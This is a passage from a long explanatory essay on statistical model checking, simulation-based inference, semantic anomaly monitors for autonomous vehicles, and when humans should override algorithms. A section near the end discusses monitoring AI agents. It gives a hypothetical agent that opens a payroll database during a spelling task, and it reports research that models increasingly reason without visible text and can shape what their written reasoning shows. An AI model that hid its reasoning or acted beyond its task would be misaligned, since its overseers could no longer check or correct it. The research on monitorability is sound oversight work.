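Gelman and Shalizi's *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* appeared in 2013 with five commentaries. The commentators all accepted that analysts should check their models, but some disputed the paper's claim that doing so means stepping outside Bayesian inference.

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, objects that the choice of the test statistic T is arbitrary. He generated 50 points from a curve, with a few outliers, and fitted a straight line. The curvature was visible in a plot. But when he measured it with a reasonable-looking statistic, which compared the two end points with the two in the middle, he got a p-value of 0.116, too high to reject the line by the usual standard. He then fitted the kind of model that had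 generated the data and searched for a statistic that would count against it. He found a contrived one, a sort of twist in the outliers, with a p-value of 0.032, low enough to reject the correct model by the same standard.

Kruschke recommends that an analyst who suspects curvature add a curvature term to the model and estimate it, instead of computing a p-value. When he did this, the 95% interval for the term ran from 0.20 to 0.26, well away from zero. This is better than a p-value when the analyst can say what the suspected pattern is, because it also measures the pattern's size. But somebody still has to notice the curve first. Kruschke agrees that a check can prompt this, and suggests that noticing may itself be Bayesian, since some theories in cognitive science describe perception as a comparison of possible patterns weighted by prior experience. If so, the overseer is considering many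 more hypotheses than the model contains, which is compatible with Gelman and Shalizi's main point.

His example of the twist is a fair warning about searching for a T that gives the desired answer, but it is a weak objection to the fault counts. An analyst who tried a thousand statistics on a correct model would still be very unlikely to find one with a probability below one in a trillion.

In *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’* (2013), Gelman and Shalizi concede that Kruschke may be right about perception. They imagine programming an AI to do the whole analysis. Fitting a model would be no problem, and they can just about imagine the AI expanding one, but they ask how it would check the model without a "homunculus", a little person inside it to judge the discrepancies. Language models can now propose test statistics, and *Calibration, Not Compilation*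 (2026) uses posterior predictive checks to find errors in statistical programs that language models have written.

Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, defend a different compromise, which keeps the odds between hypotheses but does not convert them into probabilities that add up to one. In the coin example, a humble Bayesian would report that the data favour the fair coin over the nine-in-ten coin by 1,260 to 1, without concluding that the coin is 99.9% likely to be fair. Model checking then helps show how far the odds apply to the real world, and may suggest new models to compare. Reporting only the odds removes the false certainty, but the odds still don't show when both hypotheses are poor, so the check remains necessary.

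Morey and colleagues also find a weakness in how Gelman and Shalizi treat the prior. Gelman and Shalizi use it to stabilise estimates and don't require it to express anyone's beliefs. But the meaning of a posterior predictive p-value depends on the posterior, whose meaning depends on the prior. If the prior isn't a real probability, it is unclear what a p-value of 0.03 is a probability of. Gelman and Shalizi accept much of this in their rejoinder, writing that "by refusing to commit we are also losing an opportunity to refute". The objection matters most for borderline p-values, because a p-value of one in a trillion is strong evidence against the model on almost any interpretation.

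### Using the data twice

A more technical complaint is that a posterior predictive check uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. Fitting pulls the model toward the data, including any oddities, so the check can pass a model it should fail. If the fault log covered only one day, the fitted rate would be close to that day's count, and the maximum would look normal whether there were 20 faults or 2,000.

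With ten days the effect is weaker but still large. Suppose the analyst starts from a flat prior, fits the rate to the nine days without faults and then predicts the tenth. The probability of 20 or more faults on that day is 10<sup>-20</sup>. When the fit includes all ten days, the probability of that many faults on a single day is about 3 × 10<sup>-11</sup>, roughly three billion times as high. Either figure is enough to reject the model, but a subtler misfit could go undetected when the fit includes the tenth day.

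Critics therefore say these checks have low power, meaning they often miss real errors. Several have proposed modified versions. For instance, *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models* (Bayarri and Castellanos, 2007) investigates alternatives for models with several layers of parameters. Gelman and Shalizi don't try to settle the dispute. They reply that all sides want a way to reject a model without having a specific alternative, which is true but doesn't answer the complaint about power. In practice, an extreme result is strong evidence against the model, while an unremarkable one may mean little. Holding back some data for the test helps, though it leaves less for fitting and is awkward when observations depend on one another, as they do in an epidemic.

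The statistician Stephen Senn argued in his commentary that if a simple model passes its check, the analyst then uses it as though it had never been in doubt, and so understates the uncertainty. Gelman and Shalizi admit they don't know how much this matters. They also concede to Mayo that they have no settled rule for deciding when a discrepancy is large enough to count.

### When a neural network does the inference

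Many scientific models now exist only as computer simulations. A program can generate an artificial epidemic or galaxy from a set of parameters, but there is no practical formula for how probable the real data are under those parameters. In *simulation-based inference*, researchers use simulated data to infer the parameters without such a formula. In one popular method, neural posterior estimation, they train a neural network on thousands of simulations with known parameters and then give it the real data. The network returns a posterior distribution over the parameters in a fraction of a second.

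The network has only seen simulated data. If the simulator leaves something out, the real data may be unlike anything the network was trained on. Researchers normally test a neural network on examples held back from training, but here those examples come from the same simulator. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that a good score on these examples does not guarantee good performance on real data.

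The formal agent in Gelman and Shalizi's account reasons correctly from its false assumption, but a neural network may not. According to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which presents software for this kind of inference, a network's answer may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update when the model is misspecified. Mathematicians have worked out which answers some older simulation methods settle on when the model is wrong, but Kelly and colleagues report that there is no equivalent theory for neural methods.

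One illustration uses a deliberately wrong model. The data come from a process whose volatility changes over time, while the model assumes constant volatility. The model's one parameter describes how strongly successive values are related. They are unrelated in the data, so the sensible answer is zero. An older method, which keeps the parameter values whose simulated data come closest to the real data, gave zero. Another older method gave most weight to several values, none of them zero. Of two neural methods, one did well and the other gave an answer at the very edge of the permitted range. Disagreement between methods that should agree under a correct model can be a useful warning. Anau Montel, Alvey and Weniger (2024), in *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference*, mention it as one possible diagnostic.

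A posterior predictive check detects some kinds of error better than others. In *Misspecification in amortized X-ray spectral inference*, Akbari (2026) simulated observations from two real X-ray telescopes and added errors that the network's training simulator did not contain. One was an extra emission line, a narrow spike at a single energy. With about 1,000 photons, the check ranked a spectrum with a strong extra line as more suspicious than a clean one 97% of the time. Another was a 3% error in the detector's energy scale, which neither the check nor the other methods Akbari tried could detect better than chance.

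A spike stands out because no setting of the model's five parameters can reproduce it. Stretching the whole spectrum slightly makes it look much like the spectrum of a slightly different star or galaxy, so the model can fit it by shifting its parameters, and the simulated data still match the real data. The error was small, at most about a tenth of the stated uncertainty for one spectrum, and the 3% stretch is well above the telescopes' real calibration error. But a bias that affects every spectrum in the same direction doesn't average out over a large catalogue. Akbari then retrained the network to treat the energy scale as uncertain. The bias remained, because the spectra contained almost no information about the scale. An astronomer would need another source of information, such as a separate calibration of the detector, to learn of the error.

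Anau Montel and colleagues automate the search for known kinds of error. They add many distortions to the simulator's output and train neural networks to recognise each one, on the principle that "if you can simulate it, you can test for it". Running so many tests creates the danger Kruschke described. With 100 independent tests on a correct model, there is a 63% chance that at least one p-value will fall below 0.01. Anau Montel and colleagues correct for this by running the full set of tests on many simulated datasets, recording the smallest p-value from each, and comparing the smallest p-value from the real data with those. This deals with the danger of picking T after seeing the results, but researchers still have to think of the distortions themselves.

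Another approach avoids choosing a particular T. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, recommends training a network to estimate how probable any dataset is under the simulator, then checking whether the real data are exceptionally improbable. This is in effect an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike those a system was trained on.

Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, measured how well such a test works. They simulated 1,000 outbreaks in a population of 100, in which people fall ill, recover and stay immune. Then they tested the correct model and four wrong ones, using a 5% threshold. The test missed each wrong model in more than half of trials. In 42% of trials, it rejected a model in which nobody recovers, and it did equally well against one in which the risk of infection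 doesn't depend on how many people are ill. It rejected a model with an added incubation period in 35% of trials. It almost never rejected a model in which immunity can fade, though when immunity fades slowly, the outbreaks look the same as those from the correct model.

Choosing the model with the smallest average prediction error would have been worse, because in 90% of trials this picked the model in which the number of ill people has no effect on infection risk. Chatha and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on posterior predictive checks alone. It is more clearly a warning against using average error as the test statistic, since that measure favours models whose simulations vary little, whether or not their mechanism makes sense.

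They also applied their test to a 1971 influenza outbreak on the island of Tristan da Cunha. Of 284 islanders, 273 fell ill, and 92 of them fell ill twice. One of the seven models they tried assumes that nobody can catch the disease a second time, so anyone who knew about the 92 islanders could have ruled it out without a calculation. The test did not reject it, even at a 10% threshold. The test used only the number of new cases over time, smoothed into three-day averages, which doesn't show whether the same person was ill twice. A direct comparison with the other models gave strong evidence against it, but that required someone to have written those models.

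## Which AI monitoring designs can question the whole scenario?

Monitors for cars, robots and AI agents have the same weakness as the influenza test, because a monitor can check only what its input shows. In a well-known example, a Tesla came up behind a truck carrying traffic lights that were switched off, and the car's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. The car correctly identified the objects as traffic lights, but lights on the back of a truck don't control traffic, and the image datasets used to train driving systems often don't distinguish them from lights that do.

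*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls this a *semantic anomaly*, an unusual combination of familiar things that misleads a system. Another example is pictures of stop signs on billboards, which have made cars brake for no reason. To recognise a semantic anomaly, a monitor has to represent how the objects in a scene relate to each other and what that relation normally means. The simpler designs can represent neither.

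### Confidence scores

An object detector gives each detection a confidence score, and the car can ignore anything below a cut-off. Gilpin, in *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, notes that many manufacturers do this because a car that reacts to every doubtful object keeps stopping and starting. A cut-off removes some random errors but doesn't help with the truck. Elhafsi and colleagues point out that even a detector with perfect knowledge of its own uncertainty could confidently report the stop sign on a billboard. The score measures in-model uncertainty, as did the "highest" reliability that Oko gave its alert.

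SCOD, a more careful method, estimates how much the network's answer would vary across other networks that fit the training data about as well. If their answers would differ, the data don't determine what the object is. This can expose a doubtful identification, but all of those networks might well identify the lights on the truck as traffic lights.

### Distance from the training data

One standard measure for an out-of-distribution detector is the Mahalanobis distance, which shows how far an input lies from the average of the training data, allowing for how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together. Its square is

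D² = (x − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (x − μ)

where x is the list of the input's features, μ is the list of their averages, and Σ is the table of their variances and covariances.

Suppose a monitor measures only the brightness of the sky and the brightness of the road, each scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Both are high on sunny days and low on dull ones, with a correlation of 0.9. (These figures are invented.) For two such features, a and b, with correlation r, the formula becomes

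D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

If the sky and the road are both 2 standard deviations brighter than average, D² is about 4.2. If the sky is just as bright but the road is 2 standard deviations darker than average, D² is 80, although each feature on its own is no more unusual. When the features follow a normal distribution, 95% of ordinary scenes have a D² below about 6. A monitor that uses this value as its threshold passes the first scene and flags the second.

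Elhafsi and colleagues used a more elaborate version. They compressed the intermediate features that an object detector computes from images of ordinary driving, then fitted several overlapping normal distributions to the compressed features. They set the threshold so that 5% of ordinary images would trigger a warning.

This method can detect only strange combinations of the features it measures. If those features barely change when a traffic light hangs from a truck instead of a pole, D² barely changes either. An unusual but harmless view can still produce a very high D².

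### Rules about sensors and about the world

A monitor can compare the outputs of the system's parts with each other instead of comparing the scene with past scenes. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Gilpin, then a computer scientist at MIT, reconstructed the crash in a simulator. The camera system kept changing its label for the pedestrian between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object". The LiDAR, which maps the surroundings by timing reflected light, detected a large moving object. The controls showed the car was travelling fast in a straight line.

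Gilpin's program classified the camera's output as unreasonable, because the only connection between those three labels is that such things can be found in the same place. It classified the LiDAR's report as reasonable. It then used a ranked list of priorities, with the passengers' safety first, and recommended trusting the LiDAR, slowing down and veering. The list has no separate entry for pedestrians, but the recommendation was still sensible because the program's rules count any large moving object nearby as a threat to the passengers.

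That was one simulated scenario, run three times, so it shows how the design works but not how reliable it is. The design also depends on its components disagreeing. A camera and a LiDAR would both detect solid objects on the back of the truck, so their outputs wouldn't conflict. Elhafsi and colleagues write that such checks test whether individual components are correct, but not the system's overall reasoning.

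Monitors that use rules about the world can question more of the scenario. Gilpin's *Reasonableness Monitors* proposes that each part of a machine should be able to explain what its neighbours are doing, and that a failure to find an explanation is evidence of a fault. Gilpin's *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020) turns this idea into a program that checks a description of a system's output, such as "a mailbox crosses the street". The program splits the sentence into an actor, an action and an object. It then uses ConceptNet, a large database of everyday facts, to match the verb to one of a few basic actions (here, moving) and the actor to a broad type (here, an inanimate object). Its rules allow people, animals and vehicles to move by themselves, but not inanimate objects, so it rejects the sentence. If the sentence adds "in a hurricane", the basic action becomes pushing, which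 weather can do, and the program accepts it.

Whether these rules would catch the truck depends on how the scene is described. "A traffic light moves along the road" breaks the rule about inanimate objects, so the monitor would probably have caught what the Tesla displayed. "A stop sign stands beside the road" breaks no rule, even if the sign is only a picture. The monitor would have caught the five missiles of 1983 only if somebody had already written a rule about the size of nuclear attacks.

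For driving decisions, Gilpin used a program to extract 221 candidate rules from the Massachusetts driver's handbook, then cut them to 90. The monitor judged all 24 test cases correctly. The cases covered every combination of four traffic-light states, three manoeuvres and a pedestrian being present or absent, so, as Gilpin acknowledges, a complete set of rules should get them all right. The design's main advantage is that it gives the rule behind each verdict, which an engineer can inspect and correct.

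### A language model that reads the scene

Language models have learned far more about trucks and billboards than anyone could write down as rules. Later work builds on an experiment in which Elhafsi and colleagues used a language model to monitor a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car followed a route and obeyed any stop sign or traffic light it detected. They built some scenes with ordinary junctions and others with stop signs on billboards, traffic lights on trucks, or strange objects in the next lane, such as an elephant or an aeroplane. The trick scenes made the car stop in dangerous places, including the middle of intersections.

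Twice a second, an object detector separate from the car's own turned the camera image into a list of phrases such as "a car on the road". The list went into a prompt for text-davinci-003, a now long-outdated OpenAI language model. The prompt contained four questions for the model to answer about each object: whether it is common to see while driving, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it can cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The prompt also included a worked example of a pedestrian with a bright green balloon, which a car might mistake for a green light.

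The researchers compared this monitor with SCOD and the Mahalanobis distance on 50 semantic anomalies and 1,585 normal observations. In a separate test on ordinary junctions, they measured how well each monitor flagged mistakes by the car's object detector.

| Monitor | Semantic anomalies caught | False alarms on normal observations | Detector errors caught | False alarms when the detector was right |
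|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 9% | 42% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% | 80% | 46% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% | 39% | 55% |
| Language model with perfect descriptions | 100% | 8% | not tested | not tested |

The language model and the Mahalanobis distance raised false alarms about equally often, so their detection rates of 92% and 48% can be compared fairly. SCOD raised far fewer false alarms, and it would presumably have caught more than 30% with a lower threshold.

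The 92% is less impressive than it looks because the researchers counted an anomaly as caught if the monitor flagged it at least once while it was in view, but counted false alarms separately for each observation. If an anomaly stayed in view for five seconds, or ten observations, a monitor that raised alarms at random on 22% of observations would also catch it 92% of the time. The lead over the Mahalanobis distance, which was scored the same way, is better evidence that the language model was recognising something. So is the last row of the table, since random alarms on 8% of observations would catch only 57% of anomalies that lasted five seconds.

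The statistical detectors missed most of the semantic anomalies because the images looked normal and the car's detector identified the objects correctly. Their successes were partly due to flaws in the simulation. SCOD caught 63% of the trucks carrying traffic lights, apparently because the car's detector often failed to recognise the simulated truck, a Tesla Cybertruck. The Mahalanobis distance caught 67% of the strange objects, which looked rather cartoonish.

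The ranking reversed for detector errors. SCOD measures the detector's own uncertainty, so it is well suited to catching them. The language model did not see the output of the car's detector. It read a description from a different detector, and that description could be ordinary even when the car's detector had misidentified something. The language model raised alarms less often when the car's detector was wrong (9%) than when it was right (42%). The Mahalanobis distance showed the same pattern (39% against 55%), although the paper describes it as having some ability to detect these errors. SCOD did much better than chance, but only with thresholds reset to allow false alarms about half the time.

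Most of the language model's mistakes on semantic anomalies came from the object detector's incorrect descriptions. The detector sometimes reported that a real stop sign was "on a billboard" when the scene had no billboard. With correct descriptions from the simulator, the monitor caught all 50 anomalies, and its false alarm rate fell from 22% to 8%. At ordinary traffic lights, the rate fell from 46% to 15%.

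Some of the language model's mistakes, however, were in its reasoning. In one case it raised an alarm over "a building by the road" on the grounds that it might block the view. In another it judged a stop sign on a billboard to be normal because the car should be able to obey stop signs. Changing the order of the objects in the prompt reversed both verdicts. At two observations a second, even an 8% false-alarm rate produces a false alarm about every six seconds, which is far too often for a monitor that can apply the brakes.

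### A strange scene and a failing robot

A second experiment in the same paper used a simulated robot arm that puts coloured blocks into bowls. Elhafsi and colleagues added an object that resembled the blocks or bowls in 250 trials, such as a spatula with a square purple head beside purple blocks, and an object that did not in another 250. The language model flagged 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the neutral objects. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its training images and does so badly for unfamiliar ones, flagged 51% and 24% respectively.

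But the language model's warnings didn't predict whether the arm would fail. With a lookalike on the table, the model warned in 83% of the trials where the arm failed and 90% of those where it succeeded. The arm failed about 30% of the time even with nothing extra on the table, sometimes by reaching repeatedly for an empty spot. The language model could work out that a purple spatula might be mistaken for a purple block, but it had no information about how this particular robot tended to fail.

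*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that addresses part of this problem by judging what the car does instead of how odd the scene looks. The monitor is a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. It watches a video that ends before the outcome, then predicts the action the scene requires. A fixed rule compares that prediction with the car's actual path. The system therefore raises an alarm if the car stops for a truckload of traffic lights, but not if it drives past.

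On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor caught 77% of inappropriate actions, against 54% for a version that judged the whole video in one step. Its false-alarm rate was also higher, at 12% against 7%. Nearly half of the clips showed an inappropriate action, a far higher share than on a real road. If only one clip in 1,000 showed an inappropriate action, the monitor would raise more than 150 false alarms for every correct alarm. It also warns only after the car has begun to act, whereas a monitor that analyzes the scene can warn beforehand.

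### Real driving failures

Simulated billboards may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones. Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, collected 12 real scenes that had caused failures in automated driving. The scenes included the truck with traffic lights, lines of road salt that looked like lane markings, a car covered in a picture of cyclists, and a panel across a road showing a picture of more road. An object detector described each scene, and four language models classified the descriptions as normal or anomalous, with a confidence score.

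Every answer in the table of results is "Anomaly", but the confidence ranges from 5% to 95%. For the truck with traffic lights, the four language models' scores were 85%, 85%, 60% and 18%. For a traffic officer directing cars by hand, they were 85%, 82%, 10% and 5%. A 5% confidence in "Anomaly" is hard to interpret. If an engineer had required at least 50% before accepting a warning, the models would each have caught between 8 and 11 of the 12 scenes.

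The study is weak evidence that the design works on real roads. It reports no results for normal scenes, so a program that always answered "Anomaly" would have produced the same classifications. The researchers also gave the object detector phrases written for these specific scenes, including "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights". Finding the right phrase was most of the task, and nobody could supply it in advance for a new road.

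Vision-language models can avoid this step by examining the image directly. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) warns that simply prompting one is unreliable and often requires an expensive commercial product, and proposes a structured sequence of reasoning steps instead. People check the resulting labels, and the researchers use them to train a smaller vision-language model that produces its answer in a single step. The smaller model is cheaper and faster, but it learns from a limited set of examples, so it may be worse at recognising new kinds of anomaly.

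*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes a monitor designed for speed. The monitor takes a short run of video frames and a prompt that lists constraints, and outputs only "Normal" or "Anomaly". An anomaly is any breach of those constraints, however common or rare the scene is. The constraints are similar to Gilpin's rules, but a neural network decides whether a scene breaks them.

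### Comparison with statistical model checking

A posterior predictive check can also show that a system's assumptions are wrong, but the monitors differ from it at almost every step.

| | Posterior predictive check | Mahalanobis distance | Reasonableness monitor | Language-model monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as normal | Data simulated from the fitted model | Images of ordinary driving | Anything that breaks no rule | Anything that fits the prompt and general knowledge |
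| Feature compared | A test statistic, such as the maximum | Features computed by a neural network | Types of actor, action and object | Whatever seems relevant in the scene |
| Who chooses it | The analyst | The engineer who picks the network, and its training | The author of the rules | The author of the prompt, and the language model |
| Threshold | A p-value close to 0 or 1 | A percentile of ordinary images | One broken rule | Usually a yes-or-no verdict |
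| After a warning | The analyst revises the model | Another program or person must respond | An engineer can trace the rule | Another program or person must respond, sometimes with a written reason |

A posterior predictive check tests a model against its own predictions, so it depends on what the model assumes. The Mahalanobis distance, by contrast, does not depend on the car's assumptions about traffic lights. Adejumo and colleagues come closer to statistical practice, because their monitor makes a prediction before it receives the outcome. But the prediction comes from the monitor's knowledge of driving, so it can contradict the car's assumptions even when the car has behaved exactly as designed. The monitor's check therefore resembles the pollsters' doubts about New York voters, which came from outside their model, more than it resembles a predictive check.

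Unlike the earlier methods, language models can check features that nobody chose in advance. A statistician has to think of the maximum before checking it, and Gilpin needed a rule about inanimate objects, but a language model can flag traffic lights on a truck without anyone having anticipated them. The drawback, as Kruschke warned, is that with enough features to choose from, something will look suspicious. If a scene contains ten objects and the monitor wrongly flags each one 2% of the time, independently of the others, it will raise a false alarm on about 18% of normal scenes.

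An engineer could correct for this with the method Anau Montel and colleagues used, replacing their simulated datasets with recordings of ordinary driving. The correction involves moving a threshold, so it requires a monitor that gives a graded score rather than a yes-or-no verdict. The scores that Loukas and colleagues obtained were too erratic to be much use.

A threshold can also stop working when conditions change. Elhafsi and colleagues set the Mahalanobis detector to flag 5% of observations in ordinary episodes. In the episodes with anomalies, it flagged 37% of the observations in which no anomaly was in view. A p-value similarly depends on the model's simulations being right, but an analyst can rerun the simulations for each new dataset.

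After a failed check, a statistician can spend weeks looking for a better model, but a car has to respond within seconds. In these simulations, stopping was what made the false signs dangerous, so it isn't always a safe response to a warning. A useful warning therefore has to identify the mistaken assumption, for example by reporting that the lights are cargo, which a one-word verdict can't do. In a 2024 design by Rohan Sinha and colleagues, which Loukas and colleagues summarise, a fast check compares the scene with earlier recordings, and a slower language model then works out whether the anomaly matters and chooses a response.

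### What a monitor must be shown

The jump from 92% to 100% with perfect descriptions shows how much the monitor depends on its input. The description has to include relations as well as objects, since "truck carrying a traffic light" is suspicious and "traffic light" is not. It also has to be specific. Elhafsi and colleagues found that the language model took "house on the sidewalk" to mean a house blocking the pavement. The robot arm and the inappropriate driving clips show that the monitor also needs information about what the system is about to do and the mistakes it tends to make.

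The monitor also needs some information that doesn't come from the system it is checking. If it reads only the car's list of detections, any object the car missed will be absent from that list. But it needs the system's output as well, or it will miss detector errors, as the language model did.

The same requirements apply to monitors for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands and using other software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that good monitoring can detect mistakes as well as unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that language models now commonly do this monitoring by reviewing an agent's actions, its *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes as it works through a problem), or both.

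Suppose somebody asks an agent to correct the spelling in a report, and the agent opens the company's payroll database. That command is ordinary by itself, as each of the five missile detections was, and looks strange only when compared with the request. A monitor that sees one command at a time, or doesn't know the task, therefore can't make this check.

Written reasoning can show which assumption led the agent to act as it did. If it wrote that the report quotes salaries and that it should verify them, it has misunderstood the job. If it deletes a folder after writing that the files are spare copies, a monitor with access to the backup records can check that claim. The reasoning isn't independent evidence, because it comes from the system under review, but it contains premises that the monitor can compare with other information. A monitor that sees only the actions has to guess those premises.

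*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in chain-of-thought monitoring, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile. Later evidence supports the warning. In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor were weakening in AISI's tests of new AI systems, some faster than expected. One change is that the systems increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The text may then omit the assumption that a monitor needs to question.

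OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives some reasons to expect this to continue. Its researchers measured how well language models reason without writing anything down, and how far the models can control what their written reasoning contains. Better text prediction and some changes in network design improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other AI systems could improve the second. The researchers say both are imperfect measures of how hard a system is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as AI systems become more capable. A monitor can still compare an agent's actions with its task and with outside records, although AISI says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

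## How well do people judge when to overrule a system?

People often have information that a system lacks, because they have met the patient, taken the phone call or heard the news. Researchers have tested how well people use this information in clinics, courtrooms, sales departments and child-protection offices. Many overseers override too often, because of facts that matter less than they think. But people also follow systems they have good reason to doubt, sometimes with terrible results.

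### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the problem in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In his example, a statistical table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict that he stays at home, and will almost certainly be right. Psychologists now use the term *broken-leg cue* for a rare, decisive fact that is missing from the formula and justifies overriding it.

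Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice broken legs. The difficulty is that many other facts look like reasons for an exception. Suppose that over 1,000 Fridays the professor goes to the cinema 900 times. He has a leg in plaster on ten Fridays and stays at home on all of them. He looks tired on 200 Fridays and stays at home on 40 of those. (All the figures except the 90% are invented.)

| Reason for overriding the table | Fridays affected | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Correct predictions |
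|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Leg in plaster | 10 | 10 | 0 | 91% |
| Looks tired | 200 | 40 | 160 | 78% |

Tiredness is evidence that the professor will stay at home, since he does so on 20% of the Fridays when he looks tired and on only 7.5% of the others. But overriding the table helps only if it is more likely to be wrong than right, and 20% is well below half. Since the odds start at 9 to 1 in the table's favour, a cue must be more than nine times as common on the Fridays he stays at home as on the Fridays he goes out to justify an override. Tiredness is only about twice as common. The more accurate the system, the stronger the cue must be, unless one kind of error is much worse than the other.

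Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that when a clinician claimed to see an exception to an actuarial table, Meehl's answer was to count how often such claims turn out to be right. If the clinician's exceptions do worse than the table, everyone should ignore them, however confident the clinician feels.

### When both have the same information

One of the main examples in Dawes, Faust and Meehl's review *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) is a rule for telling neurotic from psychotic patients by their answers to a personality questionnaire. The rule adds a patient's scores on three scales, subtracts the scores on two others and compares the result with a cut-off. It was right in 70% of cases. The 29 judges who diagnosed the same patients from the same questionnaires averaged 62%, and even the best of them did worse than the rule. When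 judges also received the rule's answer, they still did worse than if they had copied it, so overruling it must have added more errors than it removed.

This is good evidence about how people combine test scores, but it does not test out-of-model knowledge, because the judges never met the patients and so could not have discovered a broken leg.

Recht argues that in a contest of this kind the statistical rule wins almost by definition. Suppose that N people each have some recorded data x, and that a fraction q<sub>x</sub> of the n<sub>x</sub> people with the same data go on to have some outcome, such as a new conviction. A forecaster who makes the prediction p<sub>x</sub> for everyone with data x gets an average score of

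S<sub>avg</sub> = Σ<sub>x</sub> (n<sub>x</sub>/N) [q<sub>x</sub> S(p<sub>x</sub>, 1) + (1 − q<sub>x</sub>) S(p<sub>x</sub>, 0)]

where S(p, 1) is the score for predicting p when the outcome occurs and S(p, 0) is the score when it doesn't. The best choice of p<sub>x</sub> depends only on q<sub>x</sub>, which is a statistic. For example, if 100 prisoners have identical records and 70 of them will stay out of trouble, predicting success for all of them is right 70 times. A psychiatrist who sees only those records has no way of telling which 30 will fail. If she picks 30 at random, she can expect to be right 58 times.

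The argument applies only when the possible outcomes are few, both sides have the same machine-readable data, and the judge of the contest cares only about averages. The future must also resemble the past, because in practice nobody knows q<sub>x</sub> and the rule has to estimate it from old cases. So the argument shows that the best possible rule can't lose, but a particular rule can still be bad. Recht points out that rules go stale as populations change, and that medical risk scores may stay in use for decades after they stop working well.

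Recht's argument assumes that the person and the system have the same data, so it doesn't rule out a good override in a broken-leg case, where the person knows something the system doesn't. Whether people override well when they have extra information is an empirical question.

### Extra information is not enough

Early results were discouraging. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer extended Meehl's comparison to studies in which clinicians had information that the formula lacked, such as an interview, and still found no advantage for the clinicians. A later meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), found clinicians substantially more accurate than formulas in only 6% to 16% of studies. They did relatively worse when the data included clinical interviews. This doesn't cleanly test the value of extra knowledge, since a formula can also use an interview once somebody has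 coded it. But an interview is where one would hope to learn of a decisive fact like a broken leg, and interviews seem to have given clinicians more misleading impressions than good reasons to overrule the formula.

Dawes and his co-authors similarly concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. They thought clinicians might gain an advantage by overriding it less often, but said nobody had tested this adequately.

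*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides a larger and more recent test. It studies bail judges in an American city where an algorithm recommends whether to release each defendant before trial. The judge also has information that the algorithm lacks, such as signs of mental illness, and often overrides it. The legal aim is only to release most defendants while avoiding misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

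A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one because the strict judge releases fewer people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the result with releasing the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest. The judge had detained some of those people, so the researchers had to estimate what they would have done if released. They based the estimates on similar defendants whom other judges had released, which is reasonable because the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random.

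Judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random.

The better and worse judges had similar experience, overrode at similar rates and did so for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference seems to lie in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, while the worse ones said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence about the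 judges' reasoning suggestive, but it fits the cinema example well, because a vivid recent case feels like a reason for an exception even though it has almost nothing to do with the person in court.

Sales forecasters do somewhat better. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies. Software produced each forecast, and staff could change it if, for example, they knew a promotion was coming. On average, staff changed 75% of the forecasts. At three of the companies, the changes cut the average percentage error by a modest 3.6 points.

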